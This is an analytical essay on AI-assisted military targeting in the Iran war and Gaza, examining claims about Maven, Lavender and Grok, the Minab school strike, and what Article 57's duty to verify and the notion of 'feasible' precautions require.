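*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives part of the breakdown: more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House called all 13,000 targets legitimate, although the US strikes on the first day also hit a school in Minab. The categories it named are mostly sites and equipment, which need different checks from a suspected fighter in his home.

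It is unknown how many of the 13,000 targets were machine-nominated. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the operation "leveraged" the Maven Smart System to conduct strike missions against "13,000 targets in 38 days". CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven helped to strike the first day's 1,000 targets. Either description could refer to any of several jobs that Maven does. Its computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, but it also ranks the aircraft or missiles available for a strike and passes requests up the chain of command. If analysts identified an air base years ago and Maven only suggested which aircraft should bomb it, the base would still fit Stanley's description.

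The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples but disclosed that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next. The increase shows that staff relied on Maven more heavily, but not for which tasks. Even the CSET study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cites media reports for Maven's importance in the campaign.

### Twenty people for two thousand

The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000 comes from exercises, not from Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. The exercises began with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. The corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team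 interviewed people who built and used the system and watched one development exercise, so the claim has a better basis than a press release. But the comparison doesn't include an error rate, and the exercises didn't require anyone to check whether a practice target was actually a civilian site.

A smaller team does not necessarily review targets less thoroughly. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software takes over the gathering, people could have more time for analysis.

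Taken literally, though, the two claims imply less human analysis per target. Three per cent of the time of 2,000 people equals the time of 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 people who did nothing but analyse would do a third as much analysis for the same output. Both numbers are rough, Cukor was not describing that particular cell, and the software does some of the analysis. Even so, the saving is too large to have come only from gathering data faster.

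### Where "1,000 an hour" comes from

The figure of 1,000 an hour seems to come from the same 2024 paper. Probasco wrote that army leaders hoped to use Maven to enable firing units to make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour by "choosing and dismissing targets". This goal included rejections as well as approvals, and Probasco referred to units in the plural.

Later versions dropped these details. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* correctly called 1,000 tactical decisions an hour the "ultimate goal", but its headline referred to targets instead of decisions. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes the goal as "generating up to 1,000 targets per hour". It still presents this as a future ambition, but generating targets is different from deciding which ones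 to accept or reject.

Vision of Humanity calculates that the army's goal amounts to one decision every 3.6 seconds. Each decision would have to be made that quickly only if one person made them all in turn. If a cell of 20 shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Nobody has said how many people the army had in mind.

According to Manson, as GZERO Media (2026) reports, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day (about 210 an hour) afterwards. These figures describe the system's capacity, not how many targets people approved. The highest strike rate the Pentagon announced for Iran was over 1,000 in the first day, or about 42 an hour.

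One source, the personal website heltaher, states that the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Project Maven, confirmed in 2025 that the system was already generating 1,000 recommendations an hour. This is weak evidence without a record of his remarks. If he did say it, he was describing the software's output, which can grow without any reviewer working faster. The figure remains a goal for decisions by people.

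### Grok's share

Woodcock and Dorsey also cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of them. The official sources do not support that 40% share.

The figure of 2,000 matches one in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. The motion quotes a declaration by Stanley that Grok, through Maven, "enabled" US forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. He does not say there that Grok generated the targets. The government was trying to get the case dismissed by showing how much the military needs Grok, so it had a reason to describe the model's role generously.

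Cooper put the total for all US forces at nearly 2,000 targets and more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours. The "Grok" figure therefore covers the whole American campaign up to that point, which is inconsistent with a total of 5,000. The 5,000 figure might include Israeli strikes, though Woodcock and Dorsey do not say so.

Other evidence makes it even harder to assign a share to any one model. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language-model functions and that the Pentagon used it in the Iran war. In Bateman and Manson, Manson says that language models were speeding up the processes around a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. Klare describes a larger role, in which commanders used Claude and Maven together to generate and rank lists of targets by type. On either account, several programs and people could have handled the same target, and the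 word "enabled" would apply to all of them.

### Proposed, reviewed, approved and struck

Press accounts often treat these numbers as interchangeable. *Arab News* put 37,000 "targets" in its headline, but most of those people were names on a list. An officer called C. told +972 Magazine that when a strike fell through he moved straight to the next target, because "another 36,000" were waiting. The table separates what the sources report at each stage.

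| Stage | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | About 37,000 people at Lavender's peak (+972 Magazine) | No total; a capacity of up to 5,000 a day (GZERO Media) |
| Reviewed | "Dozens" a day by one officer, with no total | No figure |
| Approved | "Hundreds" of homes by one officer, with no total | No figure |
| Struck | More than 22,000 targets of all kinds by mid-December 2023 (OPB); "thousands of people" from Lavender's lists, according to B. | More than 13,000 targets in 38 days (Klare), however nominated |

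The gaps in the middle rows matter most for the duty to verify. Without the number of targets reviewed, nobody can tell how many the reviewers rejected, and a high rejection rate would be some evidence that the review was real. That evidence would be much stronger for a force that struck 13,000 targets after examining 40,000 proposals than for one that struck the same number after examining 13,100.

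The number of strikes doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each target. Some targets presumably also came from files that analysts had compiled before the war, and a short final check can follow longer ones.

No official or measured US figure for review time per target is public. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* finds that the degree of human oversight over the AI functions in the Iran campaign "remains unclear". Stanley has said that a human always analyses the situation and applies context and "legal intent", but has not said how long this takes.

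A senior targeting officer of the 18th Airborne Corps estimated, according to heltaher, that one analyst could process about 80 potential targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 under the older method, or 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. This is the closest available figure, but it is second-hand, and processing a potential target may only mean confirming that the object in the yellow box is a lorry. Manson, as reported by GZERO Media, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Her account is the nearest American parallel to B.'s, but it does not include review times or show that a strike followed any of the clicks.

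## Can earlier checks make up for a short final one?

Defenders of the Israeli practice argue that a few seconds can be enough for a reviewer to approve a target, because that approval may be only the last of many checks. Article 57 lets an armed force divide the work of verification among several people, so a reviewer who glances at a file that colleagues have studied for a week is not necessarily being careless. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what those colleagues examined and how long ago.

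### The defence

The Israeli military's fullest account of its process is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (2024) last updated in October 2026. Under its procedures, a trained analyst identifies each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Officers from several professions then assess the target, and an operational commander, who is never the person who identified it, decides whether to strike. According to the account, a person's inclusion in Lavender is never enough by itself to make him a target, and the army regularly updates the database and verifies its data.

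Two Israeli researchers, Mimran and Dahan (2024), answer the criticism of the 20-second check in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* by pointing to the review that follows it. They call the check "a very preliminary one" because the intelligence officer's decision then goes to a target room, where legal advisers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers revise the proposal and sometimes reject it. Mimran and Dahan say these reviewers verify the facts as well as the law. According to a 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, Israeli military lawyers vet every target except when ground troops under direct attack need immediate air support. The post also says the lawyers report only to other military lawyers, so commanders can't pressure them.

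Michael Schmitt, who with Schauss devised the formula for weighing doubt, argues more generally in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the criticism of the 20 seconds seems "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context", since most professional forces verify targets in a series of steps. He would want to know how Lavender generates its output and what happened after the officer's check. He adds that an analyst can verify some targets, such as a rocket launcher, very quickly, but that verifying a suspected fighter who isn't fighting at the moment takes far more effort.

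Schmitt thinks the software can improve verification. It can show an analyst all the available information about a suspect, including a report clearing him that the analyst might otherwise miss, and time saved on searching can be spent assessing the evidence. He suggests that in some circumstances a force that failed to use such a system might even breach its duty to take precautions. But he says he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses these tools, and he finds reports that some analysts accept the output without further assessment "especially troubling".

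### Where does the checking happen?

A process like this could make a 20-second check harmless, but its defenders disagree about which step verifies the target. Mimran and Dahan place verification in the target room. The Israeli military assigns it to the analyst, stating that "identification of targets for strike is always done by the analyst", who must examine the evidence independently. The later stages the IDF describes deal mainly with whether and how to attack, using intelligence from the analyst and the approving officer. If the process works this way, an analyst who confirms only that the target is male has skipped the step at which the army's rules require someone to establish the target's identity.

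According to B., the officer who gave the figure of 20 seconds, an examination of collateral damage came next. That examination would show how many other people might die, but not whether the man belonged to Hamas. Likewise, a lawyer who receives a file labelled "Hamas operative" can confirm that members of the military wing are lawful targets without being able to tell that the man in the file isn't a member.

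The defence would be much stronger if the target room did reopen the factual question in each case, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did. Mimran and Dahan concede that +972 Magazine's account is alarming if accurate, and they recommend that separate approval and examination in the target room apply "without exceptions". Their defence covers only targets that went through those steps, and they offer no evidence that the thousands of junior members on Lavender's lists went through them in late 2023.

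The number of steps is also a poor measure of protection. Suppose three reviewers each catch half the wrong entries on a list. If they use different sources and make unrelated mistakes, only one wrong entry in eight gets past all of them. If they all read the same file, they tend to miss the same entries, and as many as half could get through.

### Wolf's stages

Wolf offers a way to test the defence in more detail. He divides the use of a decision-support system into stages and asks how a civilian could become a target at each one.

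The process starts with legal qualification, in which the force decides whom or what it may lawfully attack. It can decide this for a single target ("this bridge") or for a whole class ("all active members of group X"). Wolf sees few signs that states use AI for this decision. A mistake about a class affects everyone in it. If a force wrongly treats a group's civil defence workers as fighters, a system that finds them accurately exposes more of them to attack.

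The force then chooses a method for deciding who belongs to the class. Soldiers might classify people when they meet them, analysts might work through files, or software might propose names for a reviewer to accept or reject. Each method has its own error rate. If analysts working alone made fewer mistakes, using them would be a possible, though slower, precaution. Wolf stresses that software is not necessarily less accurate.

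Next, the force chooses the features it will use to recognise a member, such as a uniform, a weapon or a pattern of telephone use.

In the next stage, classification, the software applies those features to each person, and a reviewer confirms or rejects the result. According to Wolf, a reviewer can catch a mistake in two ways. The reviewer can apply a feature that the software has not used, as the officers reportedly did when they checked that a target was male, or can judge whether the proposal looks plausible. Judging plausibility requires access to at least some of the underlying data, so a reviewer who sees only a name and a score cannot do it.

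Finally, the force has to identify and locate the person. This step requires a separate choice of method and features, such as a face on a surveillance camera or a telephone signal.

In ordinary combat, these last steps often happen together. A soldier who sees a man in enemy uniform classifies and locates him at the same moment, without needing to know his name. A soldier looking for one particular commander only has to recognise him. With a system like Lavender, the two steps are separate, and each can go wrong. If each is right nine times in ten and the errors are unrelated, both will be right only 81% of the time. Stewart and Hinds warn that one program's mistakes can also distort the next program's results, in a passage quoted in Klaudia Klonowska's survey of the debate, *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Lieber Institute, 2024).

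Wolf concludes that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because carelessness at one stage can undo good work at another. He imagines a force that carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to fly so high that they can't tell it from the civilian factories nearby. A report for the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign similarly said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets.

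This supports the whole-process defence up to a point. A force can do a great deal of verification before any reviewer sees a name, and a fair assessment has to count that work. But the stages check different things, so extra care in choosing the features does not establish who is in the house.

### Proxy features

A system can sometimes detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target, as when drone video shows a man loading rockets onto a launcher. More often it relies on a stand-in for that fact, which Wolf calls a proxy feature.

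A uniform is the most familiar proxy. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and their clothing is only evidence of that. In a conventional war, this evidence is usually good enough to rely on. Armed groups that live among civilians rarely provide evidence that good. According to media reports that Wolf cites, Israel used proxies such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing telephones every few months and changing addresses frequently.

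None of these features proves much alone. Many people change their telephones, for example. Software therefore combines many weak features into what Wolf calls a composite proxy feature. In his illustration, someone with all ten chosen features has a 90% chance of belonging to the group. With nine, the chance is 80% or 75%, depending on which is missing, and with eight it is about 70%. A feature can also count against membership. If the group has no known female members, learning that the person is a woman might reduce the chance from 90% to 0.1%.

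These relationships can change during a war. Frequent changes of address may distinguish militants from their neighbours in peacetime, but once bombing has driven families from one shelter to another, much of the population has moved often too. A system trained on older data would then give many more civilians high scores, even when it works as designed.

### What happens when the threshold moves

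Few members of a group will show every feature, so the force has to decide how close a match is close enough. Wolf gives the example of a strict threshold at which 99% of the people listed are real members but the system finds only half of the group. The table applies his example to a group of 10,000 members and adds invented figures for two lower thresholds, to show how lowering the threshold could miss fewer members but wrongly list more civilians.

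| Threshold | Members found | Members missed | Civilians listed | Civilians as a share of the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (99% of the list correct) | 5,000 | 5,000 | About 50 | Not applicable |
| Lower (90% correct) | 8,000 | 2,000 | About 890 | 22% |
| Lowest (70% correct) | 9,500 | 500 | About 4,070 | 68% |

At the lowest threshold, 70% of the whole list is still correct, but about two thirds of the names added by the last reduction belong to civilians. When a force lowers the threshold because it has run out of targets, as B. said his unit did, it adds the people against whom it has the least evidence. An accuracy test done at the old threshold doesn't cover these people, and they need a longer review than the people above them on the list.

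Choosing the threshold is therefore part of verification, and Wolf expects commanders to estimate both kinds of error before they set it. He also wants the force to measure how many false positives its features produce before relying on them. He argues that using the system might amount to an indiscriminate attack if the false-positive rate were extremely high and reviewers did not correct the errors.

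### What earlier work can and cannot settle

Some questions only have to be answered once. If lawyers have concluded that a group's rocket units are lawful targets, the reviewer of each launcher doesn't have to repeat their analysis. A force can also test a system before using it, and reviewers can then rely on the result.

The value of such tests depends on choices engineers make when they build the system. In her Lieber Institute survey, Klonowska points out that engineers decide whose data to label "Hamas operative" when they train a system, and whether 90% accuracy is good enough. She considers these technical decisions legally crucial. If the engineers label police officers as fighters, the system will learn to identify police officers as targets, and a test against the same labels will count those identifications as correct. RUSI warns that bias introduced at this point can also restrict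 the intelligence available at later stages. It found no indication of a process for correcting Israel's model while it was in use.

General work of this kind cannot show that a particular man belongs to the group, but someone other than the final reviewer can still establish this before the final approval. If an analyst spends a day on the man's file, compares independent sources and records the result, the final reviewer may reasonably rely on that. The defence of a short final check is strongest in this case, because someone has already assessed the man individually.

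Nobody can confirm in advance that a record will still be correct on the day of the attack. Buildings usually change more slowly than people do, so it is tempting to trust an old file on them.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Some other counts are higher.

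A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible for the strike, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The Washington Post confirmed the finding with a US official and another person familiar with the targeting, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that experts found missile fragments from the scene consistent with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to operate in this war. The US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility by September. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after 3 November at the earliest.

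The school building once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website.

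The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still listed the building as military. It passed that label to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there reportedly used it to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against recent images or other intelligence.

*Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the legal researcher Natali Gbele, applies Wolf's stages to the case and places the failure at classification. This seems right. The general legal judgement was sound, because a Revolutionary Guards naval base is a lawful target. The missiles also appear to have hit the building staff had selected, unlike the bombs that fell on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But the building had stopped belonging to that category about ten years earlier.

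Later checks could easily have missed this mistake. US doctrine assigns a military lawyer to each level of the targeting process, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have revealed it. An officer estimating civilian harm would have had the same problem, since an attack on a supposed military building might appear to endanger few civilians. Both could have done their jobs properly without discovering that the target was a school.

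A longer look at the same file would not have helped either. Reviewers had little reason to doubt the record without comparing new satellite photographs with old ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Analysts can make that comparison on request, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone asked. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the images and initial intelligence on a target are "just the start". He called the attack a failure of basic targeting doctrine, though he also said relying on outdated imagery was common. The checks before launch matter even more for a ship-launched cruise missile, because it has no crew on board who might notice a playground.

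Gbele cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that the military could presumably have identified the school from open sources, since journalists did. The journalists already knew which building to examine, but staff could have compared old and new images of fixed sites before the war began. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data on such a site with a duty to do "everything feasible", and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also concludes that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions. On the reported facts they are probably right, although both relied on press accounts of an unpublished inquiry.

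### Were the records neglected for years?

It is less certain whether the outdated label was an isolated lapse. A former DIA analyst alleges in a Sky documentary that the agency had neglected its target records for years. In Woodcock and Dorsey's account of the testimony, analysts repeatedly warned senior staff that files had gone years without review, although internal rules required the agency to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The database contained hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, of which analysts had fully developed only a small fraction. The former analyst says leaders knew about the backlog and considered it acceptable.

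If the rule covered this building, someone should have reviewed the record at least once between the school's separation from the base and the strike, even on the five-year schedule. But the rule may not have covered it if the building was among the many targets analysts had never fully developed. According to The New York Times, the agency had also historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy.

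At least one analyst reportedly noticed that the site had changed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. This account comes from US media reports from September, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes a missed note and unconnected systems. If these reports are correct, the United States had the right information but used the wrong record. More reviewers at Central Command would not have fixed this unless one of them had access to the other system.

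Three sources told CNN that in the last days or hours before the strike, officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were reportedly built into the software that staff used to develop targets. This would be worse for the United States than an undiscovered error, because staff would have known that the records needed checking. All three sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon's own findings would be the best test of their claims.

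### What part did AI play?

No public evidence shows that software nominated the school. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike, and officials told other outlets that an AI targeting system was unlikely to have caused the mistake. But by September, Pentagon investigators had reportedly found that excessive reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old images.

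These accounts may be compatible, because the earlier one concerns whether a model mistook a school for a base, while the later one concerns what people expected software to do with an old label. According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. The label could therefore have come from people and stayed in place partly because others expected the software to flag it.

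This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that staff did receive warnings. The warnings may have come from a different program, or been so general that nobody connected them with this building. Published reports don't explain the discrepancy.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI spread the faulty intelligence quickly and left people fewer opportunities to question it. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how quickly this record moved through the system or whether staff would have checked it in a slower campaign. The United States reportedly relied on an outdated map when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, long before Maven existed.

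Schmitt had suggested that decision-support systems reduce the danger of stale data because they refresh information faster than people can. They can reduce that danger only if newer information reaches them. If the 2019 note was in a system not connected to Maven, Maven could not have retrieved it.

### When a short final check is enough

A short final check can be enough when someone has already verified the particular target, the evidence is recent enough for that kind of target, and the reviewer can see that both are true. The reviewer can then focus on whether this is the same person or object and whether anything has changed. A week-old image of a runway is probably recent enough, but a week-old report that a man was guarding a weapons store may not be.

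Some targets need little earlier work because the reviewer can observe their military use directly and doesn't have to infer it from a score. Schmitt's rocket launcher is one example, and he gives another in which soldiers are taking fire from a building.

By contrast, if the officers' account is accurate, nobody had individually examined the junior members on Lavender's lists before B. listened for a male voice. If the target room did examine each man's file afterwards, as Mimran and Dahan maintain, the 20 seconds would matter much less.

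At Minab, a reviewer might have needed only a few seconds to see that nobody had confirmed the building's use for ten years, and could then have stopped the strike and asked for a new image. But checking the date protects civilians only if the reviewer has to act on it. If CNN's sources are right, the staff had a warning and went ahead anyway.

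## Can an armed force plead lack of time?

An armed force can sometimes plead lack of time, because Article 57 requires it to do only what is feasible to verify a target. If a ten-minute check would let an enemy battery fire again, a commander may be entitled to skip the check. The plea is much weaker when the force lacks time only because its own software has produced more targets than its staff can study.

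### What "feasible" means

Several governments stated at the 1977 conference what they understood "feasible" to mean, and Modirzadeh (2025) quotes four of them in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*. The Netherlands took it to mean "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time. West Germany and the United States said almost the same, but added that those circumstances included ones relevant to the success of military operations. Turkey made a similar addition.

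None of these four statements mentions humanitarian considerations, but later texts do. A 1996 treaty on landmines, which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions as those practicable in light of "humanitarian and military considerations". The United Kingdom used the same phrase in its declaration on ratifying the Protocol in 1998. A commander may therefore consider military success, but not to the exclusion of humanitarian considerations.

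The US *Law of War Manual* lists factors for commanders to consider when deciding whether to take a precaution, including its effect on the mission, the risk to their own troops, the likely benefit to civilians, the time, money and other resources it would take, and whether it would rule out other courses of action. The manual does not assign weights to these factors, so the list alone doesn't determine whether a commander had enough time for a longer review.

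### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Wolf proposes combining such factors by weighing a precaution's humanitarian benefit, the civilians it would save from death or injury, against its military disadvantages. These may be a slower operation, a later start, more staff, greater danger to troops or a lower chance of hitting the target. The precaution is feasible, and so required, if the benefit outweighs the disadvantages.

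This test differs from proportionality, which rules out only excessive civilian harm. For precautions, Wolf asks simply which of the two considerations prevails. He adds that a commander may skip a burdensome precaution only if the attack would still comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality without it.

The benefit of a precaution depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. Wolf imagines a measure that halves the rate of false positives but takes more computing time and delays the system's use. If two in ten nominations are wrong, the measure removes 100 civilians from every 1,000 names. If only one in 100 is wrong, it removes five. The delay might be worth accepting only in the first case. A force that hasn't measured its error rate therefore can't say whether a longer review would be worth the time.

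A weakness of Wolf's test is that an attacker can increase the military disadvantage of verification by choosing a faster pace. Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to check one name while the software proposes another 100. If the force counts all 100 as lost opportunities, even a modest check seems to cause a large disadvantage, which grows as the software improves. If the force compares its pace with what its staff could properly verify, it has lost nothing it was entitled to. So it matters whether the force created the time pressure itself.

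### Pressure from the enemy and pressure from a backlog

One way to tell whether time pressure comes from the fighting or from the length of the target list is to ask what would happen if the reviewer took ten minutes longer. If enemy troops are firing, or a launcher is about to move, the delay may get people killed or let the target escape. If the reviewer is working through a list of names, the main result is a longer list, and adding names doesn't make the people already on it more dangerous.

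Sometimes a force has little time when it attacks but could have done some of the checking earlier. An alert that a suspected fighter has reached home gives the force only a few hours before he leaves again. But he will probably come home the next day too, and staff can assess whether he belongs to the armed group before they ask for an alert. A force that plans to open a campaign with hundreds of strikes in one night may have good reason to launch them together, since the enemy will scatter afterwards. But it chose the date, and could have checked the fixed sites in the preceding weeks.

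Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, argues that a party cannot use lack of time to excuse a precaution it failed to take if its own choice of an AI-enabled method left less time for verification. The briefing accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but calls the concept "not infinitely elastic".

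Armed forces deliberately choose speed. The briefing cites ASGARD, a British prototype that the army tried out during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. The Ministry of Defence presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, and so help double the army's lethality. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes how, when such systems produce very long target lists, their speed can create time pressure that leads staff to skip validation or verification steps altogether.

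Human Rights Watch states its conclusion firmly, but the only authority it cites directly for the point is an academic article, not a judgment or a government that has accepted the argument. The argument is also open to objection because the usual definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances at the time and doesn't mention who created them. An officer with 1,000 names to review in an hour may really be unable to do more.

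The answer to this objection is probably that other people besides the officer have a duty. In Wolf's analysis, the duty to verify already applies when a force chooses its method of classifying people. Article 57 therefore applied to the commanders when they adopted the fast system, set its threshold and decided how many reviewers to assign, and they can't treat the results as bad luck. The reviewer may have done everything feasible even though the commanders did not.

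A 1949 report by the UN War Crimes Commission supports this reasoning. It covers the Hostages trial, in which an American tribunal tried German generals for crimes in occupied Europe. According to the report, courts should judge a person on the information available at the time "or information he recklessly failed to obtain". The passage shows that ignorance is a poor defence for someone who chose not to find out, although it concerns criminal guilt and predates Article 57.

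### How many reviewers would it take?

Because the duty attaches to each target individually, as Sari argues, the work grows with every name or building. The number of reviewers a force needs on duty at any moment is:

reviewers = (targets per hour × minutes per target) ÷ 60

The table applies this to an illustrative 1,000 targets an hour. The last column shows how many targets a team of 20 could review.

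| Time per target | Reviewers on duty | Staff for three eight-hour shifts | Targets per hour for a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 6 | About 18 | 3,600 |
| 10 minutes | About 167 | About 500 | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 1,500 | 40 |

These are minimum figures, because reviewers need breaks and targets arrive in bursts, so a team with no spare capacity soon falls behind. But some targets take less time than others. If 900 of the 1,000 were military vehicles that a reviewer could confirm in a minute each, and the other 100 were people who each took an hour to verify, the force would need 115 reviewers.

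A force can also reduce the work by reviewing only the targets it intends to strike, because the duty covers "the objectives to be attacked", not everything the software proposes. At about 42 strikes an hour, the highest rate the Pentagon announced for Iran, 21 reviewers working separately could spend half an hour on each target. They would need some extra time for any targets they rejected.

In Gaza, 100 officers working eight-hour days could have spent half an hour checking each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list in about 23 days. Investigating each person for a full day would have taken them more than a year. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for omitting a half-hour check and a better one for omitting a full investigation. But if only a full investigation could show whether someone was a fighter, the force would have had to strike far fewer people.

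The calculation also makes Wolf's comparison more concrete. Moving from 20 seconds to ten minutes per target at 1,000 targets an hour takes about 161 more reviewers. Suppose that one nomination in ten is wrong, and that the longer review catches half of these errors while the shorter one catches none. The extra reviewers would then remove 50 wrongly listed people every hour, with a little over three hours of work for each. Even if many of those people would never have been struck, it is hard to argue that the staff time outweighs the benefit. To justify the shorter review, the force would need a better reason, such as having no one else qualified to do the work.

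### Do greater resources bring greater duties?

The international lawyer Kimberley Trapp has argued that a force with greater resources has greater duties. This fits the definition of "feasible", since what is practicable for an armed force depends partly on what it has. Article 57 requires both a militia with binoculars and a force with satellites, drones and thousands of analysts to do everything feasible. That obligation requires more work from the richer force because it can compare satellite images from different years, which the militia can't do.

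One objection is that this burdens one side in a war more than the other, and might discourage governments from buying equipment that would help them protect civilians. That effect is probably weak, because armed forces buy sensors mainly to find the enemy and are unlikely to give up surveillance drones to avoid having to check the images.

It is harder to say which resources count when judging what was feasible. The report to the Yugoslavia tribunal expected commanders to have an effective intelligence system, which they can only set up in advance. This suggests that staffing decisions made before an operation are relevant too, although a force could argue that feasibility covers only the staff on duty that day, not those it might have recruited earlier. A force that has spent heavily on generating targets would find it difficult to explain why it did not provide similar resources for checking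 them.

The principle has limits. Wolf counts a precaution as having a military cost when it uses resources that could have gained an advantage elsewhere. An analyst reviewing suspected fighters can't also look for the artillery shelling a town. Trained people who know the language and the area are scarce, and a force can't quickly double their number by spending more money.

A shortage of expertise can also be deliberate. Modirzadeh cites a March 2025 report that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told Pentagon employees of plans to close two offices that worked on preventing civilian harm. Neither office's role was to approve individual targets, so the closures do not show that the United States lacked reviewers in Iran. But a government that dismisses specialists in protecting civilians weakens any later claim that they were unavailable.

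### The case for speed

The most developed argument for moving faster comes from American military lawyers preparing for what they call large-scale combat operations, meaning war against an opponent of similar strength, such as China. Modirzadeh studied their writings and military planning documents, and spoke to current and former legal advisers. She criticizes the project but presents the reasons for it in detail.

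A central text is "The Eighteenth Gap", a 2021 article by Charles Pede, then the US Army's most senior lawyer, and Peter Hayden. An army study had identified 17 weaknesses in the force after years of counterterrorism. Pede and Hayden added an eighteenth, that soldiers and the public had come to confuse the law with the stricter policies of those years. They reported that some commanders in training exercises hesitated when they needed to act. They warned that pausing to work out who could authorise a 500-pound bomb might let an enemy formation escape or, worse, get an American one killed.

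A 2025 article by two generals and a lieutenant colonel illustrates the problem with an invented officer, Major Casey, who must decide whether to strike what look like apartment buildings that probably contain important enemy weapons. He can't reach a legal adviser, and communications with his headquarters have been down for four hours. He expects tens of civilian deaths, perhaps a hundred, and concludes that the strike would be lawful. He still hesitates, partly because he remembers the criticism of American strikes in Afghanistan. The writers want to train officers out of such hesitation, while Modirzadeh suggests that the pause may be the last chance for moral and legal reflection.

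The lawyers in Modirzadeh's study accept that attackers must take precautions. They object to particular practices, including lengthy legal review, multiple independent sources for every target, and "red teaming", in which colleagues try to find faults in a proposed attack. They argue that a junior commander in a fast battle may have neither the staff nor the sensors for any of these practices.

Lack of time is a serious argument when the enemy sets the pace. A commander whose troops are under fire can't wait for a second drone, and civilians may also suffer if enemy guns keep firing. The argument is harder to apply to a long list of suspected fighters in their homes. Two of the lawyers say that officers learned their caution in counterterrorism operations, where the United States controlled the skies and could choose when to strike. Israel had similar freedom in the air over Gaza, so by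 this reasoning it had more time to check, at least for targets that were not about to attack.

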